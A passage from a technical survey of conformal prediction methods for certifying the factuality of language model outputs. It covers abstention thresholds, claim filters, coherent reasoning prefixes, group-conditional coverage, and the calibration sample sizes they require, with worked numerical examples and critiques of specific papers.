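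P(the answer is wrong | the system answers) ≤ ε.

This is closer to what a user wants to know, but it isn't always achievable. A stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers given, but it may remove right answers even faster, so the share of answers that are wrong can rise. If the model is wrong too often even when it is most confident, no threshold meets the requested error limit. The algorithm therefore also returns the limit it could certify, which may be higher than the one requested. This guarantee has two levels.

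Lee and colleagues also reverse the direction of entailment. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto require the reference to entail the answer. If the reference is "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, published in 1818", then "A woman wrote *Frankenstein*" passes Mohri and Hashimoto's test but fails Lee and colleagues' test because it leaves out the name and the date. "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, published in 1818 with a preface by Lord Byron" passes Lee and colleagues' test despite the false addition, because it still entails the reference. Answers with the same error rate under the two tests can therefore be quite different.

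Because human labels are expensive, Lee and colleagues also use unlabelled examples. They calibrate an entailment classifier on the labelled examples to limit how often it accepts a wrong answer, then use it to label the rest. The final error limit includes an allowance for the classifier's mistakes.

The proof is simpler when all the calibration answers have verdicts. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix K candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each threshold, they consider only the calibration prompts that the system would answer, and use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among such answers. With a Bonferroni correction, each limit uses δ/K instead of δ. Of the thresholds with a limit of at most α, the system uses the one that lets it answer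 most often.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single preset threshold that lets through 100 calibration answers qualifies if at most four of them are wrong. With ten candidate thresholds, the limit for each falls to two. If none qualifies, the procedure returns null.

The algorithm printed in the paper omits two of these precautions. It takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration data and calculates each limit with the full δ instead of δ/K, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also relies on the examples being independent, although the paper says it assumes exchangeability.

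*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* starts from how often the system should answer. It sets the threshold to meet that rate and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(correct | answers) = P(answers | correct) × P(correct) / P(answers)

If the model is right on 60% of prompts, and the system answers half of all prompts while keeping 75% of the right answers, then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 90% of the answers it gives are right. The paper presents its lower limit on the probability that a given answer is right as a finite-sample guarantee, but the derivation treats the share of right answers in the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With 100 calibration prompts, that share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the limit is better understood as an estimate.

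A system can also err by answering a question that has no answer, such as "When did Mary Shelley win the Nobel Prize?" *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) limits this risk separately from the risk of wrong answers to ordinary questions. The system answers only if a score for answerability and a score for confidence both reach their thresholds. In tests on models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, a threshold on answerability alone could not certify a wrong-answer rate below 31% for any model.

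### Keeping the steps that support each other

Deleting single claims suits a biography, where most facts stand on their own, but it can ruin a calculation. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a model that has to find missing coordinates on a straight line. The model works out the slope in two ways and then writes "Setting these equal gives". A claim filter removes the model's later errors, but it also deletes one of the slopes and keeps the sentence that equates them, so the argument no longer makes sense even though every remaining claim is true.

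Coherent factuality is a proposed stricter standard. A sequence of claims meets it if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. "Deducible" is left undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a pupil. The standard doesn't require relevance, so a true and well-supported digression would pass.

To apply it, they ask GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. The filter then considers only groups of steps that contain, for each step, all the steps it depends on in the graph. If the filter deletes the second slope, it must also delete the equation that uses it. Calibration chooses a threshold on the estimated risk of these groups, much as it does for single claims in a claim filter.

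The graph has to meet two conditions, but it doesn't need to show which steps are true. If a group of steps contains all its supporting steps and has some coherent order, every order that follows the arrows must be coherent. If a group that contains all its supporting steps has no coherent order, adding steps must not create one. Graphs that meet these conditions always exist, and the conditions are enough for both the lower and the upper limit on coverage to hold. Rubin-Toles and colleagues can't enforce the conditions on graphs that GPT-4o draws, but they report that the graphs met them in practice.

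Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, avoid the graph by keeping the steps in order and cutting off the end. Their method, CROP, gives each step a risk score and returns only the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, someone has 90 trading cards, 40 of them "water" cards, then loses eight water cards and buys 14 "grass" cards. The task is to find what percentage are now water cards. The model correctly finds the original total and the 32 remaining water cards. In the third step, it adds the 14 new cards to 90 but does not subtract the eight lost ones. That step has a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP keeps only the first two steps. The wrong final answer, 31%, has a risk score of 0.000, so a filter that applied the same threshold to each step separately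 would have kept it. When a model redid the work from the two certified steps, it reached the right answer, 33%.

A prefix fails if it contains an error the judge has marked. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the prefix, so CROP uses the highest threshold that meets the same calibration rule as conformal abstention. If no threshold qualifies, it returns an empty prefix, which again counts as a success. The guarantee is marginal and holds however the steps within a solution depend on each other.

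The order of the steps affects which errors matter. In a claim filter, one confident error is enough to force a high threshold. In CROP, a confident error does no harm if an earlier step already has a high enough risk score to end the prefix. But CROP also discards correct later steps that don't depend on the error.

### Choosing among whole answers

A filter that deletes too many claims from an answer can't add anything to replace them. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead changes which answers the system is likely to return, without editing their text. The method scores each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are true, then multiplies the scores. An answer is eligible only if the product reaches a threshold, so longer answers need higher-scoring claims to pass. Three claims with scores of 0.95 give a product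 of 0.86, but ten give 0.60.

In principle, the system samples from a posterior, which is the model's own distribution restricted to eligible answers. In practice, it draws a fixed number of answers, such as 20, and picks at random among the eligible ones. Because there may be no eligible answers, the system can always abstain. Abstaining has a preset weight β and counts as factual.

Suppose β = 0.1 and four of the 20 answers are eligible, three right and one wrong. Their combined weight is 0.9 × 4/20 = 0.18, and the weight of abstention is 0.1. The system therefore abstains with probability 0.1/0.28, or 36%, and returns the wrong answer with probability 16%.

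Raising the threshold can increase the risk of a wrong answer. If it removes one of the right answers but not the wrong one, the probability of a wrong answer rises to 19%. The usual proof therefore doesn't apply, because it requires that raising the threshold never increase the risk. Emmenegger and colleagues restore this condition by assigning each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. They then choose the lowest threshold at which (the sum of these risks over the calibration prompts + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

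The marginal guarantee holds exactly for the system that picks from a fixed number of draws. It extends to the model's full restricted distribution only in the limit as the number of draws grows. Calibration also requires a verdict on each of the 20 draws per prompt. Because the method can return only answers the model can generate, it has to abstain more often on subjects outside the model's knowledge.

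### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

Deleting claims helps little when the answer is a single fact, because removing that fact leaves no answer. Making the wording vaguer also enlarges the entailment set, but still gives the reader some information. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) automates this rewriting.

The method samples many answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds other groups until the included groups contain a share λ of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits the included answers and excludes the rest.

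Suppose ten samples for "When did Brexit happen?" give 2020 five times, 2016 three times and 2019 twice. With λ = 0.5, the answer is 2020. With λ = 0.7, the method adds 2019 because it is closer to 2020, even though 2016 is more common. The claim might become "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020". Adding 2016 first would have made the set awkward to describe. Jiang and colleagues describe the answers to the rewriting model as the beliefs of an error-prone agent, because the model otherwise tends to leave out answers it would classify as false.

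In theory, each increase in λ gives a claim that follows from the previous one, but a language model writes the claims and may turn a true claim into a vaguer one that is false. The method therefore tests values of λ with the learn-then-test procedure, which doesn't require risk to fall as λ rises, and obtains a two-level guarantee. The judge doesn't penalise vagueness, so "Brexit happened in the 21st century" would count as correct.

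## Guarantees for each topic and level of difficulty

A single threshold can meet its target on average but miss it on particular topics. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated one claim filter on eight kinds of subject, with a target of 80% of filtered outputs containing no false claims. For texts generated by Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model from 2025, 88% of the filtered outputs about films had no false claims, but only 65% of those about artworks did.

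This doesn't violate the guarantee, which is marginal. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but for none under age 25.

### Why no method can cover every prompt

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage on every individual prompt, whatever the distribution of prompts and answers. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem from the 2010s showing that, for numerical predictions, any method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more general version, in which each possible answer must be in the prediction set with probability at least 1−α, the target coverage.

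Suppose a prompt x is not in the calibration set, and a second distribution differs from the real one only in that the right answer to x is y. Calibration data from the two distributions look the same, so the procedure must treat x the same way under both. The guarantee must also hold under both, so the set for x must include y at least 90% of the time. This is true for every y, even an absurd answer. A procedure could meet the guarantee by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, and a claim filter could meet it by deleting everything nine times out of ten.

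The theorem applies to inputs that never repeat exactly. Prompts can repeat, but most are too rare to appear in a calibration set, so the same reasoning applies in practice. Assuming that similar prompts behave similarly would rule out the distributions that cause the problem. But this assumption is hard to check for text, and the guarantees that Barber and colleagues cite for this approach hold only as the amount of data grows without limit.

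Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An ordinary marginal method can reach it with an error level of 0.5%, because even if all its failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of that group. The resulting sets are very large, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. Smaller sets are hard to achieve because the goal covers every such group, and a group could consist of just the prompts on which the method fails. A useful guarantee has to be limited to groups that the user names before calibration.

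### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to guarantee coverage for each group is to calibrate the groups separately, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Suppose the user has 19 calibration answers about inventions and 19 about artworks, with α = 0.2. The claim filter uses the 16th smallest safe threshold within each group, which might be 0.70 for inventions and 0.95 for artworks. The usual rank argument applies within each group, so both have at least 80% coverage. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also enforces validity separately for each group.

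Mondrian calibration requires groups that don't overlap, but a biography can belong to several groups at once if, for example, its subject is a woman, a scientist and rarely looked up. The user could treat each combination as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and with α = 0.1 each would need at least nine calibration examples for a finite threshold.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

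Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow overlapping groups by replacing the sorted list of scores with a regression. They start from the pinball loss, which measures how badly a threshold t fits a calibration score s:

loss = (1−α)(s − t) if s is above t, and α(t − s) if s is below t

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 per unit of distance for a score above the threshold and 0.1 per unit for a score below it. Raising the threshold slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each score above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for each score below it. These changes cancel when 90% of the scores are below the threshold, so the total loss is smallest at the 90th percentile. Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case where the threshold t is the same for all prompts.

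Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold vary with the prompt x:

t(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + β₂φ₂(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x)

The user chooses the features φ, and the regression fits the weights β. A feature can be a number, such as the length of the prompt, or an indicator that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The function class is the set of all functions that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose the weights are 0.70 for a feature that is 1 for every prompt, 0.10 for the indicator for medical prompts and 0.12 for the indicator for prompts about obscure subjects. The threshold is then 0.80 for an ordinary medical prompt and 0.92 for an obscure medical one.

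The regression also has to include the new prompt, whose score is unknown. In principle, the method tries every possible score s, refits the regression with s included, and accepts answers with score s if s is at or below the resulting threshold. Gibbs and colleagues found an algorithm that avoids most of this refitting. Leaving out the new prompt would be simpler, but in their simulations coverage then fell noticeably below the target when there was one feature for every 10 to 20 calibration examples.

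The guarantee follows from the fact that, at the minimum, no change in a weight can reduce the loss. Changing the weight on the medical feature moves the thresholds of medical prompts only. The costs must therefore balance among the medical prompts alone, which means that, apart from ties, 90% of them have scores at or below their own thresholds. The regression treats the new prompt exactly like the others, so by exchangeability a new medical prompt also has 90% coverage. For each group G in the function class,

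1−α ≤ P(covered | prompt in G) ≤ 1−α + (number of groups) / ((n+1) × P(G)),

where n is the number of calibration prompts and P(G) is the share of prompts in the group. The upper limit assumes that scores vary continuously.

With 999 calibration prompts and five groups, a group with 10% of the prompts has coverage between 90% and 95%. With 20 groups, the upper limit for a group with 2% of the prompts is above 100%, so it has no effect. Coverage is still at least 90%, but the threshold may be so cautious that the output is of little use. Randomising the threshold gives exactly 90% coverage on average. Like the marginal guarantee, this guarantee averages over calibration sets.

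### Which groups to name

Guarantees for two overlapping groups don't extend to their intersection. Coverage could be 90% on medical prompts and 90% on prompts about obscure subjects, but much lower on prompts about obscure medical subjects, unless the user adds a feature for that combination. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that users typically don't know the right function class, and that the larger sets may be less useful.

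The size of the calibration set limits how many features can be used. Once there are more features than calibration examples, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the set contains every answer. Gibbs and colleagues can handle richer function classes by penalising complicated thresholds, but coverage may then miss the target by an amount the user has to estimate.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied overlapping groups of biographies, defined by demographic attributes such as whether the subject is a man or a woman. The standard claim filter did well over the whole dataset but not within the groups. One of their remedies is a regression on group membership. The other, called patching, starts from a single threshold and finds the group with the largest coverage error, weighted by group size. It recalculates that group's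 threshold from the group's own examples and repeats. Because the groups overlap, correcting one group's coverage can disturb another's.

Both remedies improved coverage within groups and also helped over the whole dataset. But Liu and Wu found the theoretical stopping rule for patching too conservative and stopped early, so their patching results are evidence of how the method behaves without a proved guarantee.

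### Biographies of famous and obscure people

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the regression to claim filters. Each calibration answer's score is its safe threshold, and the regression predicts how high the threshold must be for a given prompt. The method works for any measure of harm that is zero for an empty output and never increases when the filter deletes a claim.

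For one experiment, Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled only 25 biographies by hand. To label thousands, Cherian and colleagues used a language model to check each claim against relevant Wikipedia passages. They then grouped the people into five bands by their page views in January 2023, from under 100 to over a million.

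A single threshold gave uneven coverage across the bands, and outputs about people who probably appeared rarely in the model's training data were substantially less likely to be correct. The conditional method brought coverage close to the target in every band by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. Its threshold was a smooth function of page views, with no indicators for the bands, so the theorem did not guarantee this coverage in each band.

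An output counted as correct in this test if it contained at most three false claims. Cherian and colleagues relaxed the standard because the claim scores did not separate true claims from false ones well in the biographies. They suggest that allowing a few false claims suits tasks where errors do little harm, such as holiday recommendations.

### Learning a better claim score

A conditional guarantee doesn't improve the claim scores, so it may require deleting even more from the answers to hard prompts. Cherian and colleagues address this with conditional boosting, which combines several claim scores and learns a weight for each.

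They tested it on about 4,850 health questions from four collections, again with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their four scores for each claim were its agreement with five additional answers, the model's stated probability that the claim was correct, its position in the answer, and the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked to judge the claim.

The learning algorithm repeatedly splits a separate part of the data in two. It calibrates the conditional threshold on one half, counts the claims kept in the other, and adjusts the weights to keep more. Adjusting the weights requires knowing how the threshold changes with them. Cherian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the threshold depends only on the scores of the few calibration answers that the regression fits exactly, so they can calculate the change directly. They also replace the abrupt switch between keeping and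 deleting a claim with a smooth curve.

With a 90% target, mean retention rose from 24% using the agreement score alone to 39% using three additional scores and learned weights, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefits of the two changes. In another test that started from an equal mix of scores, learning the weights still increased retention substantially.

The learning has to account for the conditional guarantee. In a simulation with numerical predictions, an earlier method that used only a marginal constraint sometimes produced shorter intervals, but its coverage was extremely poor where the data were noisiest. Conditional boosting kept coverage near the target throughout.

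### Promising less to keep more

Even at 39% retention, the filter deletes most of the answer. Cherian and colleagues' other remedy, level-adaptive calibration, lowers the guaranteed probability for prompts where a 90% guarantee would require deleting too much of the answer. In their example, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", the filter deletes nearly all of the model's answer at 90%. Level-adaptive calibration keeps almost the whole answer but guarantees only a 63% probability that it contains no false claims.

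The target in the medical experiment was to keep at least 70% of the claims. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the filter at 50 error levels, and find the lowest one at which each answer keeps at least 70% of its claims, there and at every higher level.
2. Fit a regression that predicts an error level high enough for about 85% of prompts, using features such as the length of the answer and the average claim score.
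3. Restrict the predicted error level to between 0.1 and 0.5, so that the promised probability is between 50% and 90%.
4. Calibrate the threshold on separate data, giving each example its own error level in the pinball loss.

A promised probability of correctness that varies between prompts is useful only if it matches how often the outputs are correct. Cherian and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To guarantee this, the function class must include indicators for ranges of the promised probability, such as 60% to 65%. The share of correct outputs among prompts in that range then equals their average promised probability. If the function class contains only a constant, the guarantee is only that these two quantities are equal across all prompts combined. In a simulation of that case, the promised probabilities bore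 no relation to the actual coverage of individual predictions.

On the health questions, the guaranteed rates ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by checking whether a reference answer supported it. A language model wrote some of the reference answers, so an unsupported claim was not necessarily false.

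The value of a 63% guarantee is debatable. It allows a 37% chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim and does not identify which one, so someone deciding about a vaccine would still have to check every claim. The 90% version of the same answer is safer but contains almost no information. The 63% guarantee might still help a system decide which answers to send to a human reviewer. Under the stricter standard for the biographies, which allowed no false claims, the guaranteed probability was unlikely to exceed 50%.

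### Difficulty instead of topic

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same regression to sampled sets, in a method called Conditional Factuality Control. A separate model, the verifier, scores each sampled answer, and lower scores are better. The regression uses the prompt's difficulty to predict the best score among the right answers. Harder prompts therefore get a looser threshold and larger sets.

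In a simulation with a 90% target and ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold gave 57% coverage at the worst level. Conditional Factuality Control raised this to 89%, with slightly smaller sets on average.

The results on real questions were more mixed. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Ye and colleagues drew five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024, and scored them with a verifier of 72 billion parameters. They measured difficulty by the average verifier score and divided the problems into five equal groups. With a 95% target, they obtained these results:

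| Method | Coverage | Coverage in worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 96% | 87% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 95% | 80% | 4.73 |
| Conditional threshold, shortened set | 95% | 88% | 2.35 |
| Conditional threshold, full set with safety margin | 95% | 89% | 4.59 |

In the worst group, the conditional thresholds gave clearly higher coverage than the single threshold, but returning one answer per problem did almost as well with much smaller sets. All the methods remained well below 95% coverage in that group. The theorem didn't guarantee 95% there because the function class contained a quadratic function of difficulty and no group indicators. Sampling is also most likely to produce no right answer in hard groups, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

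On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the version with shortened sets covered 76% of questions, below its 80% target. This version discards any answers sampled after the best accepted one, so it can lose the only right answer, and the theorem applies only to the full set. The full set with a safety margin covered 80% of questions overall and 76% in the worse of two groups, compared with 65% for a single threshold. A plain regression that left out the new prompt also covered 76% in the worse group, so on these questions the gain came from letting the threshold vary, not from the exact conformal correction.

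The choice of features mattered more. With a 70% target, a feature based only on how much the sampled answers disagreed gave the shortened sets 45% coverage in the worse group, lower than the 49% from a single threshold. Ye and colleagues report their main results with the best features they found.

The safety margin comes from a two-level version of the guarantee. The theorem conditions only on the calibration set and averages over all prompts, so it gives no guarantee for a particular group of prompts, even though it is called conditional.

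### Adapting without named groups

Rubashevskii and colleagues propose a filter that does not require a list of groups. A small neural network, trained on part of the calibration data, predicts the appropriate threshold for each prompt from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The method divides each score by the threshold predicted for its prompt, then uses the rest of the calibration data to find a single conformal threshold for the rescaled scores.

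The marginal guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the network is fixed before the second step. Nothing is proved about coverage on individual topics, but it was much more even in the tests. They used 300 texts in each of eight categories and an 80% target. The last two columns show how far coverage was from 80%, averaged over the categories:

| Method | Uses category labels | Artworks, Gemma-3 12B | Films, Gemma-3 12B | Average gap, Gemma-3 12B | Average gap, Mistral 7B |
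|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | No | 65% | 88% | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Adaptive | No | 81% | 80% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Separate thresholds | Yes | 80% | 80% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Conditional boosting | Yes | 82% | 81% | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |

Separate thresholds, the simplest method, came closest to the target, so other methods are unlikely to do much better when the categories are known and each has enough examples. Conditional boosting tended to exceed the target, which the theorem's upper limit allows. These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. On a single split, the adaptive method's coverage in a category typically differed from its average by five or six points.

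Making coverage more even did not make the outputs longer. The adaptive filter deleted more than 80% of all claims, about as many as the single threshold did, including roughly four in five of the correct ones. For artworks described by Gemma-3 12B, raising coverage from 65% to 81% meant deleting 89% of the claims instead of 81%.

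## How many labelled examples calibration needs

The size of the calibration set affects whether a guarantee is possible, how close actual coverage comes to the target, and how much work the correctness judge has to do. Nine labelled examples can be enough for a 90% guarantee, but keeping coverage close to 90% may take about 1,000.

### The smallest calibration set that works

The threshold rule takes the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ in a sorted list of n scores. That position exists only if

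n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A user who tolerates a 10% error rate needs at least nine calibration examples. The minimum is 19 for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%. With fewer examples, a claim filter has to delete every claim.

SCOPE-Gen, which filters sampled sets in stages, needs more labelled examples because Kladny and colleagues calibrate each of its three thresholds on a separate part of the data. If the stages share a 10% error level equally, each is allowed to fail on about 3.5% of prompts. Each stage then needs at least 28 usable examples, or at least 84 in total.

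A two-level guarantee requires a higher minimum number of calibration prompts. If a setting has no misses on n calibration prompts, its p-value is (1−ε)^n. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs 29 prompts to pass with no misses, 46 with one miss, and 103 with five. If ε is 0.01 instead, it needs 299 prompts even with no misses.

### How much coverage varies

With nine examples and a 10% error level, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores, so a single unusual answer can change it a lot. The marginal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but most users calibrate once and keep the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto list this as a limitation of their claim filter.

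The coverage that one particular threshold achieves on future prompts is its realised coverage. To find its distribution, replace each score with the share of all prompts that score at or below it. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is the share that corresponds to the threshold, so it behaves like the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, where k is the threshold's position in the sorted list. This gives a beta distribution:

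realised coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vladimir Vovk. It assumes independent examples. If there are ties, coverage can only be higher. When (n+1)α is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1−α and the variance is α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many examples. For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

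| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost 0% |

The distribution of coverage across calibration sets is the same for a good model and a bad one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a user draws a calibration set that gives low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92% for a 90% target. Keeping coverage within one percentage point of the target for nine in ten calibration sets would take roughly 2,500 examples.

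Rounding also matters in small calibration sets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calculates how far average coverage exceeds the target. The excess is zero only when (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number. With 18 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score and average coverage is 94.7%. A nineteenth example brings the average down to exactly 90%, so the filter can delete less.

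A user with few examples can still guard against an unrepresentative calibration sample by choosing a more cautious threshold. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 50 examples, they can let at most one calibration score exceed the threshold. Average coverage is then 96%. With 1,000 examples, up to 84 scores may exceed it, and average coverage is only 91.5%. More labels allow smaller sampled sets or longer filtered answers at the same level of confidence.

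### Calibration noise and test noise

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand for each of three datasets, although Cherian and colleagues put the number of labelled biographies at 25. Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of outputs without false claims had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits.

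Part of this spread comes from calibrating on only 25 answers, and part from testing on only 25. Even if the true coverage were exactly 80%, the observed share in a test of 25 answers would have a standard deviation of eight points. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) combines the two sources of noise in a beta-binomial distribution. Applied to two halves of 25, it gives the following standard deviations:

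| Target | From calibration | From testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6 points | 7.7 points | 10.8 points |
| 90% | 5.1 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |

The observed spread of nine points lies between the two combined figures, so it is about what chance alone would produce. Mohri and Hashimoto expect the spread to shrink to zero as the calibration set grows, but the test set would have to grow too. With unlimited calibration data and 25 test answers, the standard deviation would still be eight points at an 80% target.

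The average over the splits was very close to the target, but this is weak evidence that the filter works well. Shuffling the same 50 answers makes every rank equally likely, so apart from ties the average must be near the target even if the claim scores are useless. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeated splits as a check that the code is correct. The number of claims the filter keeps is a better test of its scores.

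### Counting the judgements

With 500 calibration prompts and a 90% target, realised coverage has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If a method draws 20 answers for each prompt, the judge may have to give 10,000 verdicts. A claim filter uses one answer per prompt, but if each answer contains ten claims, the judge must still give 5,000 verdicts.

Labelling each claim can take some effort. Mohri and Hashimoto used Google to check claims and sorted them into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false. They did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies.

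Some verdicts are unnecessary because they can't affect the threshold. This is why the judge can stop at the first right answer in SCOPE-Gen. Kladny and colleagues compared the average number of verdicts per prompt with that of conformal language modeling:

| Task | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| X-ray reports | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 |

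For the 600 calibration prompts, this would reduce the number of verdicts needed on X-ray reports from 12,000 to about 2,500. These tests used a 30% error level and models from 2023 or earlier. A stronger model would usually produce a right answer sooner, so it would need fewer verdicts. Programs did all the judging, so the tests did not measure how much of an expert's time the method saves.

Simply drawing fewer answers works less well. When Kladny and colleagues limited conformal language modeling to 10 draws instead of 20, the judge had half as many X-ray reports to check, but the share of calibrations that found no valid setting rose from 24% to 82%.

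A similar shortcut exists for claim filters that allow no false claims. The judge can start with the highest-scoring claim and stop at the first false one, because that claim's score sets the safe threshold. If an answer has no false claims, the judge must still check all of them.

These shortcuts add no assumptions because they leave the calibration scores unchanged. Choosing which *prompts* to label, as an active-learning system might, is riskier. If the judge labels only prompts on which the model's uncertainty seems high, the calibration prompts are harder than those in use. The two sets are then no longer exchangeable, and the standard guarantee does not apply unless calibration corrects for the selection.

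### Calibrating without correctness labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, replace correctness with typicality. They turn each response into an embedding and measure how closely it points in the same direction as the other responses in its batch. For a batch of m responses, the nonconformity score is

1 − √(sum of cos²θ over the batch) / √m,

where θ is the angle between the response and each member of the batch, including itself. Suppose three of four responses are identical and the fourth is unrelated. The three identical ones score 1 − √3/2, or 0.13, and the fourth scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The method keeps responses that score below a calibrated threshold.

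A new response is then guaranteed to count as typical with probability at least 1−α. This does not mean the response is likely to be true, because the scores would be the same if the three identical responses were all wrong and the fourth was right. The proof also requires the batches to be independent draws from one distribution and the responses to be exchangeable within each batch.

Pang and colleagues tested the method by calibrating on all but one question and applying the threshold to the remaining one. Coverage was close to the target on most datasets, but on NQ-Open, a set of real Google questions, it was 89% against a target of 95%. They attribute this to small batches of similar responses, which produce near-ties in the scores. Ties normally raise conformal coverage, so differences between the batches may also have contributed to the shortfall.

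On every dataset, the responses the filter kept were closer to the reference answers than those it removed. This test was relatively easy, though, because Pang and colleagues had mixed outliers into the batches.

They also propose a second step, conformal alignment, which uses reference answers from past batches to choose how strict the typicality filter should be. Its guarantee can cover factual quality, but it needs labels during calibration. *Taming Variability* (2025) also uses ground truth for calibration, then relies on a label-free signal that takes little compute. Its batching and resampling reduce the number of calls to the language model. Neither method removes the main labelling work, which is in calibration, because ordinary claim filters also need no verdicts on new answers.

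### Labels from a model

Cherian and colleagues instead had a language model do the labelling, which let them calibrate on 2,354 health questions in one experiment and up to 7,246 biographies in another. For a single threshold with a 90% target, calibration sets of these sizes would give standard deviations in coverage of about 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points, though this precision means little if the labels are wrong.

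Other methods combine many synthetic labels with a few trusted ones. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) adds a large synthetic dataset to a small real calibration set. The synthetic data can come from a generative model or a related population. The prediction sets would be more useful if the two distributions were similar, but the method does not assume that they are.

*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses synthetic labels to learn how the threshold should vary between inputs. The method estimates the pinball loss of a candidate threshold rule on a large pool with synthetic labels, then corrects the estimate using examples that have both synthetic and trusted labels. If the loss is 0.30 on the pool, and trusted labels give a loss 0.05 higher than synthetic ones on the paired examples, the corrected estimate is 0.35. The method uses separate examples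 with trusted labels to set the final threshold.

Because of this last step, the marginal guarantee holds even if the synthetic labels are poor. On eight datasets with numerical outcomes, the method made coverage more even across inputs and the prediction sets smaller. Labels from a language model brought similar gains in a study of human ratings. None of these tests measured the correctness of free text. Synthetic labels also do not reduce the number of trusted labels the final step needs, which is at least nine for a 10% error level. With 50 trusted labels, realised coverage would still have a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

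### Keeping tuning data separate

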